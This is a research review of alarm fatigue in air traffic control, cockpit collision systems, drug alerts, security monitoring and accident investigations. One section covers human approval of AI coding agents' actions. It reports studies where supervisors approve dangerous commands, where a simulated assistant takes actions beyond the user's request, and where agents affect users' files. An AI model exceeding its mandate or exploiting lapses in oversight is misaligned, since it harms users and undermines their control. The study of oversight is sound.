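Air traffic controllers and pilots leave better records of their responses to alerts than nurses do. Radar systems store each aircraft's path and tapes record conversations between controllers and pilots, so researchers can learn what people did after an alert without filming them or relying on their memories. Radar records from US control centres show no sign that false alerts make controllers neglect true ones. Pilots often fail to follow commands from their collision-avoidance systems, but such commands are so rare that alarm fatigue is an unlikely cause.

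### True and false conflict alerts

Controllers at en-route centres, who handle aircraft between airports, have a system called conflict alert. It uses each aircraft's current speed and heading to predict whether two of them will come too close within about two or three minutes (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012, *Separation Management*). If so, their labels flash on the controller's radar screen. The prediction can be wrong if one of the aircraft is about to turn or level off.

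Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five US facilities. They judged 47% of the alerts false. (A journal version from the same year counts 495 alerts, 45% of them false.)

The researchers coded an alert as true if the two aircraft were heading for a loss of separation, meaning they would come closer than the rules allow. They counted the controller as having responded if the track showed a change in an aircraft's path. But a controller who turns an aircraft in time prevents the loss of separation that would have proved the alert true, so whoever codes the alert has to work out what would have happened without the turn. The controller may also have planned a change of path before the alert.

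Wickens and colleagues did not find that centres with a larger share of false alerts had more ignored true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation, all of which a cry-wolf effect should produce. They found that controllers often acted before the alert.

Five centres are too few for a sensitive test. If each centre counts as one data point, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Centres also differ in traffic and staffing, which could hide an effect of false alerts. The result is better evidence against a large cry-wolf effect than against a small one.

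### Alerts that drew no response

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned its own study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed to have missed or mishandled alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) used voice tapes instead of radar tracks. The researchers mostly chose the sectors and hours with the most alerts. Analysts listened to the five minutes before and after each alert. They counted a response if a controller addressed the danger when speaking to a pilot or another controller, for example by telling a pilot about nearby traffic or instructing one to turn or climb.

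The sample contained conflict alerts and low-altitude warnings, which predict that an aircraft will fly too close to the ground or an obstacle. Terminal facilities handle aircraft near airports.

| Alert | Facility | Number | Share with a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | En route | 231 | 38% |
| Conflict | Terminal | 376 | 56% |
| Low altitude | En route | 46 | 9% |
| Low altitude | Terminal | 132 | 39% |

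Overall, 55% of the 785 alerts drew no response. The FAA's database contained no operational error, such as a controller breaching the separation rules, for any of the alerts in the selected sectors and hours. The lack of response therefore may not reflect alarm fatigue, although a similar figure in a hospital study might look like it.

Many of the alerts needed no response. In en-route conflict alerts, 52% of the aircraft were military aircraft, training flights or others whose movements controllers had often arranged in advance. Of all en-route conflict alerts, 31% lasted only one radar update, or 12 seconds at most. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to resolve a conflict, so a controller's response to one of these brief alerts could not have ended it.

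Some responses were also not recorded on the tapes. Controllers who sit side by side can settle a problem face to face, and a controller can look at the two aircraft, see that they will pass safely and say nothing. Bonafide and colleagues counted a Philadelphia nurse's glance at the central monitor as a response, but a controller's glance at the radar screen was not counted. "No response" therefore includes controllers who correctly decided not to act as well as any who did not notice the alert, and only the second group could be evidence of fatigue.

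Of the 394 aircraft in conflict alerts that received a response from controllers, 67% received it before the alert. The alert still came because pilots take time to carry out an instruction and radar takes time to detect the change. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021) point out in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* that controllers cannot tell the system they have already dealt with a problem.

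Wickens and colleagues judged about half of conflict alerts false, while Allendoerfer and colleagues judged up to 87% of them unnecessary. These figures can differ because an alert about a real conflict is true even if the controller has already resolved the conflict, but the controller learns nothing new from it. The 87% appears to be the 62% of en-route conflict alerts that drew no response, plus the roughly two-thirds of the other 38% for which controllers had acted before the alert.

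That sum counts every unanswered alert as unnecessary, which assumes the controllers were right not to act. The lack of errors supports this assumption but doesn't prove it. With no errors in 1,573 conflict alerts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500. At that rate, the 14,968 conflict alerts that the five en-route centres alone had in 68 busy hours would have led to nearly 30 errors.

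### Slow responses and different definitions

For 130 aircraft, the controller's first response to the conflict came after the alert. Most of these responses were advisories about nearby traffic, and half of the advisories came more than 78 seconds after the alert. Controllers may have learned to discount alerts, or they may have been waiting for more information. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) describes controllers who wait in this way, much as Dutch nurses seemed to wait to see whether an alarm would last. Controllers gave three instructions that were plainly aimed at the conflict, with a median delay of about four seconds. This is a very small sample, and analysts identified these instructions partly by their urgent wording, so their speed isn't surprising.

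The voice tapes also show that radar tracks can miss controllers' responses. Of the 394 aircraft that controllers responded to, 91% received an advisory but only 32% received an instruction to change course, height or speed. An advisory alone may not change an aircraft's path, so Wickens and colleagues would have counted many of these responses as non-responses. The two studies may share some data, because both covered five en-route centres and Wickens commented on the FAA team's analysis.

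Allendoerfer's FAA team warns that unnecessary alerts desensitise controllers. The team bases this warning on research in other fields and acknowledges that its own data do not show how the alerts affected performance. It also argues that the alerts fall far below Wickens and Dixon's 70% reliability threshold. But that threshold also counts the times a system is correctly silent, while the team's figure covers only alerts.

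Rein and colleagues assessed a related tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. It passed a similar threshold of 65% when they generously counted the times it was correctly silent, but fell well short when they left those times out. They also reviewed 12 experiments and found no reliable link between the share of an aid's alerts that were correct (its PPV) and how much the aid improved performance.

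### When almost every alert is false

The alert system at a control centre in West Africa was far less accurate. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined all 315 of its short-term conflict alerts from January to November 2023. Three controllers reviewed each alert and found that only two of the 315 were true, a PPV of 0.6%, which is much lower than in any of the laboratory experiments.

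Only one aircraft was involved in 229 of the false alerts. The system combined radar data with the position each aircraft broadcast, and when these differed, it displayed one aircraft as two and warned of a conflict between them. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft at all. The remaining 55 false alerts involved two aircraft at a safe distance. Diack and colleagues attribute these to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

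The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many, and 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it. Most students in the chemical plant experiments also checked alarms if they could, even when only 10% were true. But the controllers' survey offered only these two answers, and they may not want to admit to ignoring a safety alert.

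The centre had about one of these alerts a day, too few to overload anyone. It is more likely that controllers inhibited the alerts because they had learned to discount them. Most of the false alerts were also easy to recognise, since a controller could see two labels on the same spot. Controllers also had more accurate alerts that warned them of conflicts earlier.

None of the 315 alerts led to an incident, but only two were true, which is too few to show much about how well controllers respond to true alerts. Inhibiting the alerts might do no harm for years and then hide a real conflict, as has happened in some crashes.

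### Pilots who do not follow commands

Airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). If another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS warns the pilot and commands a climb, descent or other adjustment to vertical speed. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate which should go up and which should go down, so a pilot who does the opposite of what TCAS commands may steer towards the other aircraft. Under international rules, pilots should respond within five seconds.

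Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, cite a 1993 survey by Ciemier and colleagues in which pilots had deliberately not followed 24.7% of commands to avoid other aircraft. Their reasons included seeing the other aircraft or knowing its plans from the radio. Pritchett and Hansman also cite DeCelles (1991) for a similar tendency among pilots warned that they were too close to the ground.

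Later estimates vary widely. Fortune (2015) reported on a study by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic control coordinator, that sampled more than 800 flights. Eurocontrol's *TCAS RA Not Followed* gives results from a survey of 3,800 pilots, conducted with the airline association IATA. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarises a 2020 Eurocontrol study, updated in 2021, that used a year of radar recordings.

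| Source | Evidence | Share not followed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ciemier and colleagues | Pilot questionnaire | 24.7%, all deliberate |
| Fortune | Sample of over 800 flights | About 25%, or 36% for follow-up commands |
| EUROCONTROL | Survey of 3,800 pilots | 15% |
| *Assessment of Pilot Compliance* | 1,176 commands, 8 seconds after each | 45% or 62%, depending on the method |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show that compliance has got worse since 1993. A pilot who climbs too gently may believe he has obeyed, and would say so in a survey, but his response would count as too weak in the radar study.

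Even within the radar study, the result depends on the criteria used. Under one set, 34% of pilots were flying in the opposite direction to the command after eight seconds, but only 1% were under another set that made more allowance for aircraft that had to change direction. Much of the difference probably comes from aircraft that were climbing when they received a command to descend and had not yet finished levelling off. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the pilots' and controllers' federations quote the 34% and call the trend alarming, but the figure may greatly exaggerate how often pilots manoeuvre in the wrong direction.

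The choice of method does not explain other results as easily. Only about 55% of pilots were complying after 12 seconds under both sets of criteria. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with direct orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the order lasted.

### Whether false commands are to blame

Pilots are very unlikely to become habituated to these commands, because they receive so few. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that the Eurocontrol study covered nine million flight hours. The study had 1,176 commands long enough to analyse, or about one for every 7,700 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flew 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every ten years. Pilots could still learn to distrust the system from its milder warnings about nearby traffic, which require no manoeuvre.

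Many pilots don't follow a command because they trust their own eyes more. In the survey of 3,800 pilots, seeing the other aircraft accounted for 45% of the commands not followed. US rules allow pilots to disregard a command if they can clearly see the other aircraft. Lack of practice may explain some weak or late responses. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots train for some of the rarer and more demanding commands only about 30% of the time.

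A pilot's own judgement can be worse than the alerting system's. Pritchett and Hansman describe their earlier simulator experiment on closely spaced parallel approaches, in which two aircraft land side by side. Participants did not follow the system's commands in 40% of approaches, and they lost separation more often in those approaches. They seemed to use a simpler rule than the system did to decide when the other aircraft was a threat.

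In a second experiment, Pritchett and Hansman displayed the rule behind the alert on the traffic screen. Participants then reacted closer in time to the alerts, although the improvement was not statistically significant for the more sophisticated of two alerting rules. The experiment had only 12 participants, none of them airline pilots. If the result holds for airline crews, showing pilots the reason for an alert could improve compliance without changing how often the alerts are right.

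Manufacturers have tried to reduce unnecessary commands and improve responses. Airbus describes one function that reduces commands in crowded airspace and another that helps crews follow those that remain. The second function should correct weak responses, but it will help less when a pilot has decided the command is wrong.

A few crews would not have received a command. On an average day in the Eurocontrol data, about 50 aircraft flew with the system in a mode that reports traffic but gives no commands, and 122 flights had it out of service. The radar data can't show whether any crews had switched commands off because they distrusted them.

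### Why controllers differ from students in experiments

Differences in PPV and stakes explain part of the conflict with the laboratory results. About 53% of the alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied were true, and participants in Getty and colleagues' experiment mostly responded quickly at that PPV. Students in the chemical plant study ignored many alarms at a PPV of 0.5, but they lost no more for missing a fault than for responding needlessly. A controller who considers a collision thousands of times worse than checking a false alert should attend to every alert at any of the five centres.

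Controllers can also see the traffic, so they can check most alerts on the screen where they appear. In the laboratory, a quick and reliable way to check alerts nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect.

Controllers also look for conflicts all the time, so the alert is only a second source of warning. If a controller responds before the alert, that response can't depend on whether the controller trusts it. Timing can distinguish this explanation from checking, because a check prompted by the alert must come after it. The FAA's figures suggest that controllers had acted before the alert for about two-thirds of the aircraft they responded to.

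Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, instead credit controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with their task. There is some evidence that rules and accountability matter. On one of the FAA's tapes, a controller tells a pilot that the low-altitude warnings on an approach come from badly set limits, but that controllers have to pass them on anyway. Allendoerfer and colleagues also report that supervisors and controllers hesitate to suppress alerts in case they are blamed for an accident.

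Professionalism can't be the whole explanation, because the West African controllers who inhibited their alerts were professionals too, and so are the pilots who disregard commands. Like controllers, these pilots often act on what they can see. But a controller's screen shows both aircraft and their heights, while a pilot may have only a few seconds to judge another aircraft's path through a window.

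Ruskin and colleagues also suggest that false alerts may make controllers more aware of the traffic. Ten of the 26 controllers in West Africa reported the opposite, but their alerts were mostly about aircraft that did not exist, so the controllers had less to learn from them.

Researchers can't use the records to separate the effect of training and accountability from the effect of seeing the traffic, because all the controllers were trained, accountable and able to see the traffic. A better test of the cry-wolf effect would use only true alerts about conflicts that the controller had not yet acted on, and compare responses between centres with many false alerts and centres with few. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by putting trained controllers in a simulator and hiding the traffic from some of them until they had responded to the alert.

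## Logs and interviews on software alerts: prescribers, security analysts and users of AI agents

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high or that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert and go ahead anyway. The software logs each choice, so researchers can study far more responses than they could film. But the logs don't show whether an override was a mistake. Records of how security analysts respond to alerts about possible attacks, and how programmers respond to requests from AI agents, have the same weakness.

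### What a drug-alert override can mean

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that prescribers overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many overrides are correct. For example, a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy may have since taken penicillin without trouble, or a doctor may combine two interacting drugs on purpose and order extra blood tests. In a log, these overrides look the same as those by doctors who dismissed the alert without reading it.

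Someone has to read the patient's records to tell whether an override was appropriate, as Nanji and colleagues (2014) did in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they checked to be appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients with poor kidney function at similar rates (77% and 78%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

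In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged 82% of 2,448 alert overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. By these figures, inappropriate overrides made up less than a fifth of the total but led to more than half of these injuries.

Override rates also leave out alerts that a hospital has turned off. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, note that hospitals quite often turn off alert rules that produce too many false alerts. A hospital that does this can report a lower override rate even if its doctors treat the remaining alerts as before.

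### Repeated alerts and busy doctors

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation. They used logs of the drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, such as overdue tests, that 112 primary care clinicians received over three and a half years.

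Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same appointment. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. About a quarter of drug alerts and a third of reminders were such repeats. Clinicians with more patients and appointments did not accept fewer alerts.

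Alert, attentive doctors could produce both results. A doctor with a few minutes left in an appointment may have time to act on one reminder but not five. If a doctor has already considered a reminder and decided against it, the same reminder a month later provides no new information, so overriding it again is reasonable.

Ancker and colleagues also followed newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time, which is evidence against desensitisation. The test could have missed desensitisation, though, if clinicians had stopped paying attention to such reminders years before and the new ones looked like the old ones.

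### Security alerts that are correct but harmless

Analysts in a security operations centre review alerts from software that monitors an organisation's computers and networks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on a survey of 20 people who worked in such centres and interviews with 21. The percentage in the title reflects how participants described their tools, not a count of alerts.

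Most of the alerts that the analysts called false positives were "benign triggers", the study's term for alerts in which the software correctly detects an activity that has a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator may run a tool that attackers also use. These are nuisance alarms, and analysts can recognise them only if they know who ran the tool and why.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) says that analysts learn to ignore types of alert that are usually caused by harmless local activity. Ndichu and colleagues add that some analysts skim the queue by severity or write rules that suppress whole groups of alerts. Interviews are good evidence of why analysts do these things, but they can't show how many attacks go undetected as a result.

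The share of alerts that are false depends on how a false alarm is defined. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) gives more figures from Yang and colleagues' study of the security operation where only about 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks. The operation received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, so roughly 2 to 13 of them came from successful attacks. Another 27% came from attempted attacks that failed, and 49% were correct reports of legitimate activity. The share of false alerts was therefore 99.99% if only successful attacks count as true, about 73% if failed attempts also count, and at most 24% if every correct report counts.

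Even one tool can produce more alerts than a person can examine. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) collected 15,060 alerts in one week from a single tool on a company's network, an average of one every 40 seconds. The data included a simulated attack. Six detection rules produced all the alerts, so an analyst could remove many at once by silencing the most common harmless trigger of one rule.

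### Exclusions that outlast their reasons

Analysts can add an exclusion to a detection rule to stop it from giving alerts in specific harmless circumstances. Unlike a higher threshold, an exclusion leaves the rule as sensitive as before to everything else. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied how exclusions accumulated over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products use. Organisations rarely publish their own rules, so these decisions could be observed on a large scale only in a public collection.

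One SigmaHQ rule alerts when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer, including those of the antivirus program Defender. Defender removes and re-adds its own tasks during upgrades, so each upgrade set off the rule. In December 2022, a maintainer stopped these false alarms by excluding all actions by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. The exclusion also silences the rule if an attacker deletes the tasks through a machine account.

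The researchers wrote a program to compare successive versions of each rule. It counted a revision as a new exclusion if the rule excluded more than before but covered nothing new. One of the researchers checked 120 revisions by hand. He could not classify 27, but among the other 93, 83% of the exclusions the program had counted were genuine.

Of 8,234 revisions, the program counted 1,642 in which maintainers added exclusions and 304 in which they removed them. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up excluding more than at the start and 37 excluding less. Some excess of additions is inevitable because maintainers can only remove exclusions that someone has already added, so how long exclusions last is a better measure. An estimated 87% were still in force after three years. About three-quarters of removals came within the first year, and hardly any came after two years.

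The history of one rule shows how this happens. The rule detects programs that load a Windows component for handling backup copies of files. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting a victim's files. Maintainers gave the rule 27 exclusions. 24 are still in force, and the other three disappeared only because someone rewrote them slightly. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded every program in the "Program Files" folders and left a comment asking users to replace the folders with the exact applications they had. The broad exclusion was still in the rule three and a half years later.

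Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because they hide the alerts that would have prompted analysts to reconsider them. An exclusion can therefore do more lasting harm than a person's habit of ignoring alarms, since a nurse who ignores a monitor still hears it and may change her mind if it keeps sounding.

Maintainers also did not seem to remove risky exclusions sooner. Some rules are the only ones in the collection that detect a particular method of attack. Of the 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 86% of exclusions on rules with some overlap. With only 71 cases, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

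Attackers can exploit exclusions, a danger that does not arise with bedside monitors. An attacker without special access to the computer could use 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by giving a program a suitable name. The rules are public, so an attacker can look up which names to use. The study did not examine whether attackers had exploited any exclusions, and it could not identify which exclusions were mistakes. An old exclusion may be correct, for example if it covers a backup program that is still harmless after three years.

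### How attention fades with repetition

Exclusions and overrides are choices, but people can also stop noticing a warning without choosing to. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), people viewed computer security warnings inside a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and fell further with more repetitions. It fell much less if the warning's appearance kept changing.

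This drop in brain activity is better evidence of habituation than an override log, because it came too soon for people to have learned that the warnings were usually false. But it does not prove that someone will ignore a warning. Familiar things also take less effort to recognise, so brain activity may fall even in people who still act on the warning.

Some of the same researchers followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). Over a five-day working week, brain scans and eye tracking showed that attention to warnings declined, then partly recovered between days. The recovery fits habituation better than learned distrust, since a night without warnings gives no reason to trust them more. The paper also reports a three-week field experiment in which people saw privacy-permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. They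 heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was smaller for those whose warnings changed in appearance.

People still heed some kinds of warnings despite repetition. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed over 25 million web browser warnings. Firefox users clicked past about a tenth of warnings about malicious or deceptive sites, while Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about faulty security certificates, which often have harmless causes. The two browsers' warnings also looked different, so trust alone may not explain the gap.

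### Approval prompts from AI coding agents

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a programmer's behalf. Many ask the user for permission before certain actions. An approval prompt is a kind of alert that an action might be harmful, and approving the action amounts to dismissing the alert. But many prompts appear for every action of a given type, such as running a command, even when there is no sign of danger.

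Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic published these figures when it introduced an automated check to replace most prompts and when it made that check the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The increase could mean that users had become less careful, but also that the agent was proposing better commands or that different people were using it.

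Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users click without reviewing, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because users have much more to object to in a plan, which contains many choices, than in a single command that follows from a plan they have already accepted.

The approval rate also depends on how many commands are dangerous. If one in 1,000 is, a reviewer who rejects all the dangerous commands and no others will approve 99.9%. A user who pays no attention and rejects 3% of commands at random will have a lower approval rate, 97%, but will let through 97% of the dangerous commands. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to know which commands were dangerous.

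### Tests with unsafe requests

Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation could explain the decline, although testers who reached 50 prompts before the dangerous one may also have been the fastest to click. Even early in a session, 83% approved the dangerous command, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. Testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in their own work. They also had little to lose, since the computer and the code were not theirs.

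People did better in two smaller experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), half of the requests were unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had people supervise a simulated assistant that handled errands such as email and a trip to the airport. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The table shows the results for people who had to judge every request without extra help.

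| Experiment | Unsafe requests | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 86% | Not reported |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | Half | 55% | 92% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 40% | 94% |

In both of the smaller experiments, people approved far more legitimate requests than unsafe ones, so they were not approving everything by reflex. They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because unsafe requests were common enough to keep them alert. The tasks were also very different. In Yan's experiment, nearly a third of the unsafe approvals were for calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%.

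People can also read a prompt carefully and still not understand what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial use show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine even though the file can contain any instructions. The paper covers 290 reports about agents and users' files. Of these, 31 involved prompts that were too uninformative to judge, and 80 involved users who had allowed actions without prompts.

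*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports that people approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but 24% when the prompt explained the consequences of the action. Their approval of legitimate requests fell only from 92% to 86%. Many of the mistakes with the ordinary prompt therefore happened because people lacked information rather than because they were unwilling to look.

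### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic reports that users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission prompts switched off. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

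Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company also notes that manual approval is the default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so that those who remained had better reasons to trust it. Interrupting is a weaker safeguard than approval against actions that do immediate damage, such as deleting files.

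*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If they do look more closely, they are sorting alerts by likely harm, as nurses seem to, and approving most requests quickly may be sensible.

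Other answers suggest that the sorting is unreliable. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. 21% said this of requests to read passwords or other sensitive files. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful with its actions. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could have affected both their knowledge of problems and their approval habits.

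Code review logs avoid the problems of self-reporting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-authored code fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

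Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But a reviewer who approves code has fewer faults to point out, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if people read just as carefully. The agents also received updates during the seven months of the study and may have written better code. Comparing how many defects reviewers let through early and late in the study would help to settle the question, but the study did not measure code quality.

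## Accident investigations: alarms ignored, silenced or switched off

Logs of overrides and approvals seldom show whether a dismissed alert mattered. Accident investigators start from a danger that turned out to be real and work backwards to find out whether an alarm sounded, who received it and what they did. In some of the best-known cases, people received no alarm because their own organisation had stopped it from sounding.

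People use the term "alarm fatigue" for at least four different failures:

- Nobody notices the alarm.
- Someone notices it but decides that it is false or unimportant.
- During the emergency itself, an alarm flood gives people more alarms than they can deal with.
- Someone disabled the alarm before the emergency began.

Urging staff to take alarms seriously might help if they have learned to discount them, but it can't help when an alarm never sounds or when hundreds sound within a few minutes.

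### The blocked altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hillside about three nautical miles short of the airport on Guam. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to the FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*.

Guam's approach radar had a system to prevent this kind of crash. It compared each aircraft's height with a map of the terrain and gave controllers a visual and audible alert if the aircraft was too low or soon would be. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the FAA had deliberately blocked all alerts within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, so it could warn only about aircraft in a one-mile-wide ring far from the airport, less than 4% of the area it covered.

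Controllers believed that many of the alerts were false. In 1993 FAA technicians prepared the block on alerts as a temporary solution, and the FAA's regional office approved it at the Guam facility's request. It took effect in February 1995. According to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), the FAA's technical centre reportedly agreed to the change too, but nobody documented the agreement. After the crash, the FAA could not explain its specific reasons for the block.

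The FAA missed two chances to reverse the decision. Inspectors noted the block in July 1995, but only as information, because no FAA policy on the system required a correction. They wrote in their report that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots, but investigators could not find one. The block remained in new software in April 1996, and inspectors who visited a year later did not mention it.

Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored the warnings with new settings that produced fewer false alerts, though controllers still received about 18 nuisance alerts a day. The temporary measure had lasted two and a half years, but this partial repair took less than three weeks once the FAA gave it priority. A blocked alert no longer reminds anyone of the problem, and old exclusions in security software last for a similar reason.

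### The last minute of the flight

The table shows the last 64 seconds as the NTSB reconstructed them. The aircraft had its own ground proximity system, which called out heights and warnings in an automated voice. "Minimums" means the lowest height to which a crew may descend without seeing the runway.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 64 | The blocked warning would have sounded in the radar room |
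| 44 | The cockpit system calls "one thousand" |
| 26 | It calls "five hundred", and the flight engineer says "eh?" |
| 12 | It calls "minimums" |
| 9 | It warns of a high "sink rate", and the first officer says "sink rate okay" |
| 6 | The first officer proposes abandoning the landing |
| 4 | The captain begins to do so |

The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground by about 450 feet if the captain had abandoned the landing at the "minimums" call. The crew noticed these alerts. The investigators found that the captain was tired, expected to see the runway and was confused about whether a landing aid was working. They did not blame earlier false alarms. Height calls are also routine on normal landings, which may have made them easier to dismiss. People can evidently discount an alarm because it conflicts with what they expect, even if they have no reason to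 distrust the system.

The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds would have been enough for the radar controller to notice the alert and call the airport tower, and for the tower controller to radio the crew in time to prevent the crash. It named the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause and the blocked warning as a contributing factor.

The conclusion about the 64 seconds assumes that the radar controller would have acted on the alert. He was responsible for monitoring the flight but was not doing so. A second radar display, which gave only visual alerts, showed a warning from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it, and he apparently did not see it. That warning came too late to save the aircraft, but it shows that he could miss a purely visual alert.

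An audible alert would have been harder to miss, but he might have learned to discount it. Guam's controllers would have heard about 16,000 nuisance alerts, at 18 a day, while the block was in force. In the FAA's later study of voice tapes, controllers at terminal facilities responded to only 39% of low-altitude warnings, although many of the others may have needed no response.

### Routine alarms on the Washington Metro

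On 22 June 2009 a Metro train in Washington hit the back of a stationary train, killing nine people. The Metro's automatic control system sent an electrical signal through each section of track and detected a train when its wheels diverted the signal. After technicians replaced a part on 17 June, the system missed almost every train that crossed one section. When a train stopped there on 22 June, the system treated the track as empty and signalled the train behind to accelerate to 55 miles per hour.

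Software at the control centre could detect such failures and raised alarms about them. But according to the NTSB, controllers received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds across the network. About 5,000 were for track sections where the system detected a train that wasn't there, and about 3,000 were for sections where it failed to detect a train. Only the second kind of failure could lead to a collision like this one. The NTSB found that these 3,000 weekly failures had come to be seen as a minor nuisance, according to 6abc, a Philadelphia television station.

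Controllers had little reason to look into any single alarm, because the alarms cancelled themselves and the symbol for the track section went back to normal without anyone having to acknowledge the fault. The NTSB could not tell what controllers were supposed to do about these alarms. It concluded that the number of alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that they could not have been expected to know a collision was coming.

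The investigators appear to have inferred this from the number of alarms, given the words "would have". The record would look the same whether a controller missed the alarms about the faulty section, noticed but discounted them, or took them seriously but had no instructions to follow. The NTSB mainly blamed the faulty circuit and the Metro's failure to regularly use a better circuit test it had developed after near-collisions in 2005.

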